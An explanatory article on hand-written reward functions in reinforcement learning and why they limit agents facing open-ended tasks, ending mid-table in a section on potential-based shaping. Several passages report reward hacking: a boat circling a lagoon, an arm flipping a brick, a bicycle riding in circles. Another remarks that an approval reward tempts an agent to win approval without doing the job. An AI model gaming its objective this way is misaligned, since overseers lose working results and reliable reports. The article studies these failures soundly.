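# Why hand-written reward functions limit reinforcement learning agents that face open-ended tasks

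## Rewards, tasks and open-ended learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can from its environment. Researchers have used it to train agents that play video games at a superhuman level, beat leading players at chess and Go, and steer balloons through the stratosphere. The reward comes from a reward function, a rule that scores what happens. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, observes that most systems still learn predefined tasks from hand-defined reward signals. This suits an agent with one known job, but works less well when nobody can list the tasks when the agent is built, either because they are endless or because they depend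 on what the agent will meet later.

### One task as a decision process

For a robot arm that must put a cup on a shelf, the *state* is the situation at a given moment: the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the cup, and whether the gripper holds it. An *action* is a small command to the motors. The agent chooses actions using a *policy*, a learned rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each possible action. After each action, the arm and the cup are in a new state, and the agent receives a reward.

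A Markov decision process is the standard way to write this down. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what comes next. The assumption fails if, for example, a wet cup slips more easily but the state doesn't include whether the cup is wet.

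The agent's aim is a high total over time, which practitioners call the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the robot gets 1 when the cup stands on the shelf, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step. Its return is 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.61, if it succeeds on step 50, but only about 0.14 if it succeeds on step 200. The agent therefore learns to be quick, even though the reward has no term for speed.

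Doncieux, Filliat and colleagues (2018), in *Open-Ended Learning*, describe the typical case as a designer who has a task in mind and builds the decision process to suit it. The designer decides to include the cup's position in the state, and chooses how fine the motor commands are and how heavily to discount the future. The transitions come from physics or from a simulator that someone also had to write. But only the reward function sets the objective. If the same robot in the same kitchen instead receives a reward of 1 when a cup is in the sink, it has a different task. As Colas and colleagues note, the agent ordinarily has no access to the reward function and receives only the rewards for the steps it takes.

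### Sparse and shaped rewards

The 1-or-0 reward for the cup is a *sparse* reward, meaning that the agent receives it only on success. An untrained arm moves more or less at random and may take a very long time to set a cup on a shelf. Until it does, every attempt scores zero, so the scores provide no basis for favouring one policy over another.

*Shaping* adds extra reward for progress. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, trace the idea to animal training and give the example of a robot arm that scores better the nearer it gets to its target object. For the cup, a first attempt might look like this:

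| What happens in one step | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty gripper moves 1 cm nearer the cup | 0 | 0.01 |
| Gripper closes on the cup | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gripper carries the cup 1 cm nearer the shelf | 0 | 0.01 |
| Cup stands on the shelf | 1 | 1 |

Current robotics benchmarks offer the same choice between sparse and dense rewards. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, compares its method with two human baselines. One is a sparse reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The other is a dense reward, which the benchmark's developers wrote by hand to give the agent informative feedback at most steps. In ManiSkill, a collection of robot manipulation tasks, the dense rewards typically combine a distance term with a success bonus. In HumanoidBench, which covers humanoid robots, they add up several components, including penalties for poor balance. *RDA* treats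 the sparse reward as the lower bound on performance and the dense one as the product of expert engineering.

An agent can still learn well from a sparse reward in some tasks, though. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learns to bring a crystal into a target orientation. Its dense reward depended on the direction and size of each move. In the sparse version, the agent lost 1 point at every step and gained 100 on reaching the target. Across five training runs per condition, the agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward but performed equally well by the end. The result provides little evidence about tasks where a beginner almost never succeeds by accident.

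In principle, a reward only has to specify the task, but Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022) point out in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that people often add hints about how to do it. The three shaped rows of the table are hints of this kind, because they encode somebody's belief that the way to shelve a cup is to approach it, grasp it and carry it. Reward engineering means designing a reward function so that maximising it accomplishes the intended task. Much of that work consists of choosing such hints, training an agent, watching what it does and revising.

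It helps to separate the hints from the test of success. Doncieux and colleagues define a "goal function" that contains no shaping and returns true if the agent has reached the goal and false otherwise. A more general name for this is a success check. In the cup example, the success check is only the last row of the table.

### Reward hacking

The agent can exploit the shaped reward in the table by repeatedly closing its gripper on the cup and opening it again, which earns 0.1 every two steps. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total from doing this forever is about 5. If the gripper starts 30 cm from the cup and the shelf is 50 cm further on, going straight to the cup and delivering it earns less than 2. The best policy under this reward therefore never shelves the cup.

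*Reward hacking* means earning high reward without accomplishing the intended task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course and doesn't directly reward progress around it. The researchers trained an agent on the score, which they assumed would reflect the goal of finishing quickly. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. The agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players, without needing to finish the race.

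In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) class the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. One mathematical form of shaping avoids this because it leaves the best policy unchanged. They also argue that a weak learning algorithm may miss the loophole and do roughly what the designer wanted, while a better one finds it. A slightly wrong reward can therefore become more harmful as algorithms improve.

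Joar Skalse and colleagues formalized the idea in 2022, in a definition that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates. The reward in use is the proxy, and the reward that would capture the real aim is the true reward. The pair is "hackable" if some policy ranks strictly higher than another under the proxy but strictly lower under the true reward. Circling the lagoon and finishing the race are two such policies. The definition only requires that such policies exist. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes, hackability does not determine whether the policy that training produces will be good, bad or disastrous.

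### What makes learning open-ended

The usual first step beyond a single task is a *goal-conditioned reward*, one function that takes a goal as an extra input. The designer writes a rule that accepts any target position, not just one shelf, and gives a reward when the cup stands there. The *goal space* is the set of goals that this input can express, in this case all the positions in the room. One rule now covers many tasks, but Colas and colleagues observe that in the standard version engineers still fix both the goals and the rewards in advance.

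"Open-ended" means more than "many", but researchers have used the term loosely. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) report that more than 200 machine learning papers used the phrase "open-ended learning" in 2022, but they found very few attempts to define it. Their own definition concerns a process that produces items over time. The items can be anything, including creatures in simulated evolution, reward functions and goals. An observer considers the process open-ended if, at any time, it will later produce something new to that observer. Such a process must produce infinitely many distinct items, because there is always at least one more to come.

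Whether a process is still producing anything new depends a good deal on the observer, which may be a person or a program that measures novelty. Two people watching the same process can disagree.

An open-ended reinforcement learning problem is a sequence of reinforcement learning problems in which an open-ended process generates at least one component, such as the observations, actions, transition function or reward function, or generates whole problems. In the goal-conditioned version, the process generates the goals.

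Sigaud and colleagues give two examples that meet this definition but that few people would find satisfying. In one, an agent must count to N, and N keeps growing. In the other, an agent must travel at a target speed that gradually rises towards the fastest speed it can reach. Both supply new goals forever if the observer counts every increase as a new goal. An observer who treats speeds within a centimetre per second of each other as the same will run out of new speeds fairly soon. Rewards for both examples are also easy to write by hand. In the counting task, a single line that gives a reward of 1 if the count reached N works for every N.

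Sigaud and colleagues distinguish two classes of open-ended problem. In a *first-order* problem, all the goals come from the same goal space, as with counting or reaching target speeds. In a *second-order* problem, one open-ended process generates new goal spaces and another generates goals within each of them. An agent that moved from target speeds to arrangements of cups, and then to kinds of goal that nobody had described beforehand, would face a second-order problem. A reward function written for speeds cannot score an arrangement of cups, so each new goal space needs a new reward function. Sigaud and colleagues object to an earlier framework because designers cannot supply rewards in advance for tasks they cannot anticipate. They concede that even the second-order definition includes trivial cases, because a process can generate trivial goal spaces as easily as trivial goals.

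Open-ended learning is distinct from *continual* and *lifelong* learning. David Abel and colleagues defined a continual learning problem in 2023 as one in which the best agents never stop learning. Those agents may keep switching among a finite set of policies as conditions change, without anything new ever appearing. Lifelong learning usually refers to keeping old skills while acquiring new ones.

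The definition by Sigaud and colleagues does not require the agent to get better at anything, a gap they acknowledge. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) propose an alternative that addresses this gap. They study bandits, decision problems without a changing state in which the agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward. Their central quantity, the *bit-equivalent* of a reward level, is the least information about the environment that the choice of action must carry for the expected reward to reach that level. Under their definition, an environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent keeps growing in proportion to time.

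This rules out many environments. If an agent has eight buttons to choose from, three bits are enough to identify any one of them, so a fourth bit is never useful, however long the agent plays. Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that does qualify, which is essentially an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden value, and about five in six of these values are negative. The reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, plus noise. There is always another good switch to find. An agent that considers all the switches at once turns on far too many bad ones, while an agent that considers only the first hundred eventually has nothing useful left to learn. The agent that succeeds starts with a few switches and considers more on a schedule.

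Zhu and Van Roy's agent must be given the sequence of learning targets, which they list as a limitation along with the restriction to bandits. The agent also keeps one reward function throughout, while the information it needs grows without end. By contrast, the second-order problems of Sigaud and colleagues introduce new kinds of goal.

We can ask four questions about any reward: who writes it, when, for how many tasks, and how anyone checks that it matches the task. In the cup example, the designer writes the reward for one task before the agent starts to learn, and can check the result by looking at the shelf. In CoastRunners, the reward was the game's own score, which was fixed before training and meant only for that game. People checked it by watching the agent play, and saw the boat going round in circles while on fire.

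## The argument that rewards cannot be written for unknown tasks

The designer of a robot that only shelves cups can write its one reward before switching it on. Writing rewards for a household robot that does whatever its owners ask is harder, because the designer doesn't know whether an owner will want it to sort laundry or repot a fern. In the 2018 framework of Doncieux and colleagues, an agent faces an unbounded sequence of tasks that its designers don't know at design time, the period before the agent starts to learn. The designers therefore cannot build the Markov decision processes for these tasks, including their reward functions.

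A robot designed for a single known task can still fail in unknown surroundings. *DREAM Architecture* (Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of floor-cleaning robots, which have sold in the millions. Engineers carefully tuned these robots for one well-defined job and improved them over years of tests, but a significant number of buyers stop using them because the robot's behaviour doesn't suit their home.

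### What the agent has to work out

The 2018 framework assumes that no single set of states and actions can efficiently represent every decision process the tasks require, so an open-ended agent has to build these processes as it goes along. It also assumes that the agent has a reinforcement learning algorithm that can learn to solve a task once the agent has fully defined its decision process.

The assumption about states and actions is the most debatable. Sigaud and colleagues point out that all the other multi-task frameworks they know of use the same states and actions for every task. The word "efficiently" also makes this an assumption about the resources that learning requires. Raw camera images and motor commands might serve for a great many tasks, but learning from them can take a huge amount of data.

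For each task k, the framework separates the observed reward r_k(t), which is the number the agent receives at time t, from the reward function R_k, which assigns a number to each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent also sees only the observed rewards, but a designer has already chosen states that explain them. In this framework, the agent has to find such states itself and then work out R_k.

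Suppose the household robot receives a reward of 1 at 14:03, when a red cup is on the shelf, the gripper is open, the light is on and the cat has just left the room. Any of these could be the reason for the reward. If the robot's states contain only its joint angles, the same state will sometimes bring a reward and sometimes not, and no function of those states will predict the reward. Adding the cup's position to the states may make the reward easy to model.

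This problem of interpretation is one of eight challenges that Doncieux and colleagues list, and three more concern reward. First, rewards may be sparse, a problem that unsuitable states and actions make worse. Second, the agent may have to notice from the rewards alone that its task has changed. If it no longer gets a reward for shelving cups, it may have become worse at the job, or its owner may now want the cups in the sink. Third, if the reward for one task disappears for a while, the agent must decide whether to continue that task or switch to another. No reward guides that decision, so Doncieux and colleagues also give the agent intrinsic motivations, which are learning signals that arise inside it.

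All this spares the designers from writing R_k, but something must still supply r_k(t). This gap underlies the objection by Sigaud and colleagues that designers cannot supply rewards in advance for tasks they cannot anticipate. Four of them (Sigaud, Doncieux, Duro and Perrin-Gilbert) had also written the 2018 paper. The group reads the older framework as giving each task its own externally defined reward function.

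The objection is right that designers cannot write rewards for tasks they don't know about, but the 2018 paper only requires the reward to come from outside the agent. An owner who watches the robot and rates it could supply r_k(t) years after the designers have finished, without anyone writing a reward function. The objection therefore defeats the framework only if the designers must supply the reward.

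Sigaud and colleagues prefer approaches that start with goals, which the agent may generate itself, and then reward the agent for reaching them. But someone still has to write a goal-conditioned reward, and their definition doesn't specify who. For a goal such as "make the living room look welcoming", writing the reward is most of the work.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The premise about unknown tasks is older than either paper. Weng, McClelland and colleagues argued in *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (2001) that programmers of future robots would not know what the owners were going to teach them. They wanted a "developmental program" that would run from the robot's "birth" while people raised it. Such a program can't be specific to any task, because the tasks are "unknown at the time of programming".

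Their argument is mostly about representations, with little about reward, but they did have a working way to supply it. A robot called SAIL explored on its own while a human "robot-sitter" pressed a "good" or a "bad" button to encourage or discourage its behaviour. The programmers didn't need to know which behaviours would lead the sitter to press either button.

Dewey (2014) discusses the design of rewards in *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* (Dhakan, Merrick and colleagues, 2018) summarises his conclusion as being that rewards that produce the desired behaviour become more complex to design as AI becomes more general and autonomous. This is weaker than saying that nobody can write the rewards, but it is also broader, because it applies even to a known task if the agent has enough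 freedom in how to do it. Dhakan and colleagues add the stronger claim that, in many changing environments, designers can't always know beforehand which tasks an agent should learn, and so sometimes can't design the reward in advance.

### Four separate claims

The complaint that hand-written rewards are a bottleneck combines at least four claims. They are easy to confuse, and different things would weaken each of them.

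| Claim | Does it apply to known tasks? | What would weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cost grows with each new task | Yes | Reusing rewards, or cheaper ways of writing them |
| Nobody can specify an unknown task | No | Writing the reward after the task appears |
| The world supplies no reward | Yes | An existing score, or a person who gives rewards |
| Errors accumulate | Yes | Checks that catch flawed rewards |

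If an engineer needs three days to write one reward, 100 rewards take 300 days, and rewards for an endless sequence of tasks can never be finished. Much of the time may go into deciding what the task is. Dhakan and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep a table-tennis ball on an elastic string bouncing above a paddle. The reward could count the bounces or depend on the ball staying above the paddle, and either version might lead to odd behaviour. Still, this is a problem of time and money, and one piece of reusable code can reduce it a lot.

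Designers can't write a rule specifically for a task they have never thought of, even if writing rules takes no effort. This is close to a logical truth, but it doesn't limit what they or somebody else could write later.

A milder version of the problem arises when the task is familiar but the circumstances are new. According to *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), designers tend to picture particular training scenarios and make sure that the reward works there. When the agent then meets something else, such as a new type of terrain, maximising the same reward may lead to behaviour that nobody wanted. The paper proposes that the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training setting, infer the true objective from it, and plan cautiously in new settings. This helps with unexpected circumstances within a task, but it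 can't reveal a task that the designer never had in mind.

A video game keeps a score, but nothing in a kitchen produces a number when a cup reaches the shelf. This is easy to overlook because the usual mathematics takes the reward function as given. In a real kitchen, somebody has to install sensors and write code, or judge the result in person. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, observe that engineers provide the reward in AI research, whereas accounts of animal learning ultimately attribute it to evolution. Some biologists derive reward from the body's need to keep variables such as temperature within safe limits. Hamidi and Deacon reply that the limits themselves still need an evolutionary explanation.

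If 2 percent of hand-written rewards have a serious flaw and flaws occur independently, the probability that 100 rewards are all sound is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. The probability that every reward is sound falls below one half at 35 rewards. For a 90 percent chance that all 100 are sound, the designers would have to reduce the flaw rate to about 0.1 percent.

Independence means that finding a flaw in one reward doesn't change the chance of a flaw in another. Real rewards are unlikely to be independent, since the same people often write them, reuse the same code and share the same misunderstandings. At the opposite extreme, there might be a 98 percent chance that all 100 rewards are sound and a 2 percent chance that all are flawed. The expected number of flawed rewards is two in both cases. Two may be acceptable if a flawed reward just wastes a training run, but not if it can lead a robot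 to injure someone.

If reviewers catch and repair nine flaws in ten, 0.2 percent of the rewards remain flawed, and the chance that all 100 are sound rises to about 82 percent if the flaws are independent. This assumes that the reviewers can recognize a flawed reward.

### What the argument leaves open

Together, these claims make a strong case against having designers write a separate reward function for every task before the agent starts to learn, but they don't rule out other arrangements.

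One way to reward unknown tasks is for a user to give the reward later, as SAIL's robot-sitter did. This works for any unknown task, because the person who wants it done is there to judge the result. But it replaces the work of writing a reward function with the work of judging attempts. If an agent needs 10,000 attempts and the user takes five seconds to judge each, the user spends almost 14 hours on one task. People can also misjudge results, which matters a great deal when training language models on work that is hard to check.

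Designers can also write one goal-conditioned reward in advance and leave the goals until later. Dhakan and colleagues wrote general rewards for four types of goal: maintaining a state, approaching one, avoiding one and achieving one. Their reward for a maintenance goal is:

r(S_t) = σ if d(S_t, G) < ρ, and φ otherwise

Here S_t is the current state, G is the state to maintain, d measures the distance between them, and ρ sets how close they must be. The reward σ is higher than φ. No particular task appears in the formula. If G is an upright pole on a cart, the agent has to learn to balance the pole, and if G is a certain distance from a wall, it has to learn to keep that distance. Dhakan and colleagues tried their rewards on a small mobile robot, using goals from an existing goal-generating program. They also combined simple rewards into compound ones for more complex behaviour.

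The formula needs a meaningful distance d, though. It is obvious how to measure the distance between two positions on a floor, but not between an untidy room and a tidy one. And if the robot's state has no variable for smell, no choice of G will make the robot remove a smell. So a goal-conditioned reward covers unknown tasks only if they fall within a goal space that somebody has already described.

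### One reward in a rich world

A bolder answer is that an agent may need only one simple reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving an agent's maximisation of reward in its environment. A squirrel that acts to minimise its hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the places and keep other animals from stealing them. It can develop memory without a separate goal for it, because its environment makes memory useful for avoiding hunger.

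Silver and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, draw their best evidence from the board game Go. Earlier researchers had split the game into parts such as openings, tactics and endgames, and given each part its own objective. DeepMind's program AlphaZero received a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every step before the end. It learned all these parts, found new openings, and combined them into one style of play, which had been very difficult with separate objectives. Silver and colleagues expect the same to happen on a larger scale in richer worlds.

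"Reward is enough" (Silver et al., 2021) suggests that the choice of reward may not matter much for developing general intelligence. Its example is an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do very well, the agent might have to navigate to beaches, understand tides, use vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, persuade people to help, or build a corporation that collects pebbles.

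This would be a serious answer to the argument about unknown tasks. The agent could learn to quarry without a new reward, even if whoever wrote the pebble reward never thought of quarrying. One line of code written in advance would produce an unbounded series of subtasks. But Silver and colleagues present this as a conjecture and give no guarantee of how much experience an agent would need. Go is also a much easier setting for learning than a beach, because the rules determine exactly who has won and a program can play against itself millions of times.

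The main problem is that an agent may be able to do what people want without being motivated to do it. An agent that has learned to handle delicate objects while collecting pebbles might be able to repot a fern, but it has no reason to unless that brings in more pebbles. *The Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay, concedes this in a passage quoted in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. It says that a single reward may be enough for broadly capable intelligence, but doesn't appear to give people a general-purpose AI that they can steer towards whatever behaviour they want.

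A simple reward may not stay simple when the agent has a useful job. Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness, and *Reward is not enough* (2022) replies that such a robot needs more constraints the more it can do. A robot that can only wipe surfaces can't do much harm in pursuit of cleanliness, but one that can also lift, carry and talk might throw away the dirty plates or persuade the family not to cook. Each new ability gives the designers another thing to rule out, so Dewey's principle applies within a single task.

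Silver and colleagues partly answer both problems. They suggest in a footnote that occasional human inspection could measure the robot's cleanliness, and they mention positive user feedback as another possible reward. Designers can write "maximise the user's approval" in advance as a single reward, and users can decide later, task by task, what earns their approval. This seems the most promising form of the idea, but it relies on users being able to tell whether the job was done, and it gives a capable agent a reason to win their approval without doing the job.

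### Which goals a reward can express

*Reward is enough* is about the abilities that come from pursuing one reward. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton had earlier proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. If Sutton is right, every unknown task has a suitable reward, and the remaining problem is finding it.

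On one reading, the hypothesis is true but useless. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) considers the goal of taking a specific desired action in each state. A reward of +1 for the desired action and −1 for any other expresses this goal perfectly. But to write this reward, a designer must already know the right action in every state, which leaves the agent nothing to find out.

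*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines a goal as a preference ranking of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. When chance plays a part, the ranking is of lotteries over histories. The paper proves that a reward depending only on the latest observation and action can represent such a ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms.

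| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | For any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other | Serving both justice and mercy, with no way to compare them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third outcome, at the same odds, leaves their order unchanged | Gathering food while keeping the average risk under a limit |
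| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any chance of a disaster, however small, for a small gain |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ that depends only on that step | Serving whichever drink the guest ordered earlier |

The first four are the classic conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern for treating choices under risk as maximising an expected value. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, which generalises earlier conditions and makes it possible to hand out the value one step at a time. If u is the value of a history, t a single step and h what follows, the five axioms together give

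u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is the discount that applies after it. With γ constant and below 1, this is the discounted return from the cup example.

The drinks example shows what the fifth axiom excludes. After a guest orders tea, a history in which the robot serves tea is better than one in which it serves coffee. After an order for coffee, the ranking is reversed. In the equation, the order is the step t, which can add the same amount to both futures and shrink the difference between them but can't reverse their ranking. A designer can get round this by keeping the order slip in view, so that the robot's observation when it serves the drink includes the order, but only if the designer knows that the order matters.

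Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, use this theorem to argue for caution. They credit the reward hypothesis with much of the field's success and don't propose abandoning rewards. But they argue that anyone who writes down such a reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, whether or not it should. They doubt completeness in particular. A walk on the beach and a breakfast may not be comparable, but a reward function has to place them on a single scale. They also note that independence excludes some risk-sensitive goals.

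A made-up example shows how independence can fail. An animal can forage far away, for 10 units of food and a 20 percent risk of death, or nearby, for 4 units and no risk. It wants as much food as possible while keeping its average risk at or below 10 percent. Foraging far away exceeds the limit, so the animal prefers to forage nearby. Suppose a coin flip now determines each day whether it forages or stays home, where it finds no food and faces no risk. Foraging far away then gives an average of 5 units at a 10 percent risk, which is within the limit, while foraging nearby gives 2 units. The animal now prefers to forage far away, even though the coin flip adds the same chance of staying home to both options.

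The best plan is to go far half the time and stay nearby the other half, for an average of 7 units at a 10 percent risk. No single reward makes this plan strictly better than both of its parts, because its expected reward is the average of theirs and can't exceed the higher one. Hamidi and Deacon argue that many biological drives have this form, since an animal must keep variables such as temperature within lethal limits rather than maximise them.

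Hamidi and Deacon also claim that evolution as a whole violates completeness, because it produces grass and grasshoppers without any ranking between them. This is less persuasive as an objection to the reward hypothesis, because evolution may have no goal for a reward to express, and they say they aren't contesting the hypothesis on its own terms.

Abel and colleagues also object that researchers tend to treat learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. Every Markov decision process has at least one best policy at which to stop. They would rather treat learning as endless adaptation. This view differs less from *Reward is enough* than it seems to, because Silver and colleagues also expect an agent of limited capacity in a very complex world to keep adapting, even with a reward that never changes.

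Sorting laundry and repotting a fern may well satisfy all five axioms, so the exotic goals are probably not the household robot's main problem. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that constructs a reward from any ranking that satisfies the axioms, and they extend the theorem to the usual practical case, in which a designer has the preferences and a separate agent learns. But the algorithm needs the ranking as input, and a designer who has never thought of a robot repotting ferns has no ranking of the ways to do it. The designer could declare all outcomes equally good, which satisfies the axioms, but the robot would then get the same total reward for potting the fern as for dropping it on the floor.

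## Writing a reward for one task: a robot arm stacks two bricks

Stacking one Lego brick on another avoids most of the difficulties with unknown tasks. The designers know the robot, the objects and the aim in advance, and anyone can see whether the first brick is on top of the second. Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind gave this task to a simulated robot arm in 2017. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* lists every term of the reward they used and describes some versions that failed.

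The arm had six joints and a gripper with three fingers. Each attempt lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, so the arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up one Duplo brick from a table and stack it on another. At each step, the policy set the speeds of the joints and fingers. Its inputs included the positions of both bricks and their distances from the "pinch site", roughly the point where the fingertips would meet if the gripper closed.

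### The reward, term by term

The agents learned nothing about the full task from a sparse reward of 1 for every step at which the bricks were stacked. Similar sparse rewards were enough to teach an arm to lift a brick, or to stack a brick that was already in its gripper. But random movements are very unlikely to produce a successful grasp and then a successful stack.

Popov and colleagues therefore added rewards for earlier stages. They defined three conditions:

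- *Reach*: the pinch site is inside an imaginary box around the first brick.
- *Grasp*: the first brick is more than 3 cm above the table, which should be possible only if the arm is holding it.
- *Stack*: the first brick is inside a small box around its correct place on the second. The program measures this relative to the second brick, which can move.

They also wrote two terms that change smoothly with distance:

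r₁ = 1 − tanh²(w₁d₁)

r₂ = 1 − tanh²(w₂d₂)

The distance from the pinch site to the first brick is d₁, and the distance from the first brick to its place on the second is d₂. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so each term equals 1 at zero distance and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The weights w₁ and w₂ control how fast the terms fall. With w₁ = 10 per metre, for example, r₁ is about 0.79 at 5 cm and 0.07 at 20 cm.

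The full reward depends on the most advanced condition that holds:

| Condition | Reward per step | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.125r₁ | Draw the gripper towards the first brick |
| Reach | 0.125 | Reward arrival at the brick |
| Grasp | 0.25 + 0.25r₂ | Reward lifting, then draw the brick towards the second one |
| Stack | 1 | Reward the task itself |

The final formula in the paper's appendix appears to contain a misprint. It calculates r₂ from the distance between the first brick and the gripper, but r₂ is defined using the distance between the first brick and its destination. The same mistake in the program would have given the arm almost 0.5 per step for holding the brick anywhere.

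Popov and colleagues tested partial versions of this reward, training ten agents in each condition. With rewards only for grasping and stacking, the agents learned to grasp, but very slowly. When they also got a fixed reward for reaching the brick, they learned to grasp much sooner but still didn't learn to stack. Only the full version, with both distance terms, taught the whole task when every attempt started with both bricks on the table. Learning it took fewer than 10 million steps, equivalent to less than 10 hours on 16 robots. The trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of tests from 1,000 random starting positions.

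### Three designs that failed

In one failed version, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the arm to grip the brick in a way that made stacking impractical. In another, the arm picked up the brick but didn't stack it, because it would lose the grasping reward before it started receiving the stacking reward.

This second failure can happen even if stacking earns more in total. Suppose holding the brick earns 0.25 per step, 50 steps remain, and placing it takes five steps that earn nothing. Continuing to hold it earns 12.5, while stacking earns 45. But an agent that has never completed a stack has experienced only the loss of the grasping reward, so it may learn to avoid the movements that lead to the larger reward.

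In the third and best-known failure, the arm flipped the brick over. The program measured the brick's height at the wrong point, its bottom face according to Krakovna and colleagues, so turning the brick upside down raised that face without lifting the brick. In a reply to a reader, they clarified that the arm received a fixed grasping reward once the face was above 3 cm. Placing the upside-down brick on the other one would have been harder, and the extra height would have earned the arm nothing more.

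A fuller description of the intended result would require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. These conditions are easy to leave out because they are obvious to people.

### What carries over to another task

By a rough count, the final reward contains 22 design decisions. Fourteen are numbers: seven thresholds for the three conditions, five reward amounts and the two weights. Four are reference points on the gripper and bricks. The other four are the division into stages, the rule that only the most advanced stage counts, the use of the second brick's coordinates, and the shape of the distance curve. Popov and colleagues made all these decisions before the final training runs, for one task with one kind of brick.

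Some of them would be useful elsewhere. The table compares two possible next jobs for the same arm.

| Decision | Stacking cups | Opening a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stages | Keep | Reach and grip the handle, then pull |
| Counting only the most advanced stage | Keep | Keep |
| Distance curve | Keep, but check the weights | Keep, but check the weights |
| Reference points | Choose new ones | Choose new ones |
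| 3 cm lifting threshold | Check against the cup's shape | Replace, since the handle doesn't lift |
| Stacking condition | Measure for cups | Replace with how far the drawer is open |
| Reward amounts | Test again | Test again |

Popov and colleagues expected the general recipe to work for many tasks made up of stages, but warned that designers must take great care with the details. Their published reward is only the end result of the design process, so readers can learn little from it about how well people usually write rewards. Other researchers have tested that directly.

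The simulator gave exact brick positions, but a physical setup would need extra equipment to find them. Popov and colleagues suggest that a contact sensor on the second brick could replace their complicated stacking condition.

They also avoided most of the shaping by starting attempts partway through the task. When attempts began at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack, the sparse reward was enough. Every agent learned the task within a million steps, about a tenth of the earlier limit. But this method requires a controller or a human demonstrator that can already do the task.

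### When shaping is safe

A sensible hint can change the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the two researchers rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point, because it earned a reward whenever it was heading towards the goal and received no penalty for the rest of the circle.

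We can reproduce the problem with three places, A, B and C, each closer to the goal than the last. From C, the bicycle can either finish or turn back to A. Reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the attempt, and each step of progress earns an extra 1. A lap from A to B to C and back to A earns 2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, circling forever earns a discounted total of about 67, while riding straight to the goal earns less than 13.

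The slides present a 1999 paper of the same name by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, which gives a remedy. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that a designer can safely add any shaping reward of the form

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential function Φ assigns each state a number, usually an estimate of how promising the state is. The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves back.

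In the bicycle example, let Φ be 0 at A, 1 at B and 2 at C. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses γ = 1:

| Move | Reward for progress only | Potential-based reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
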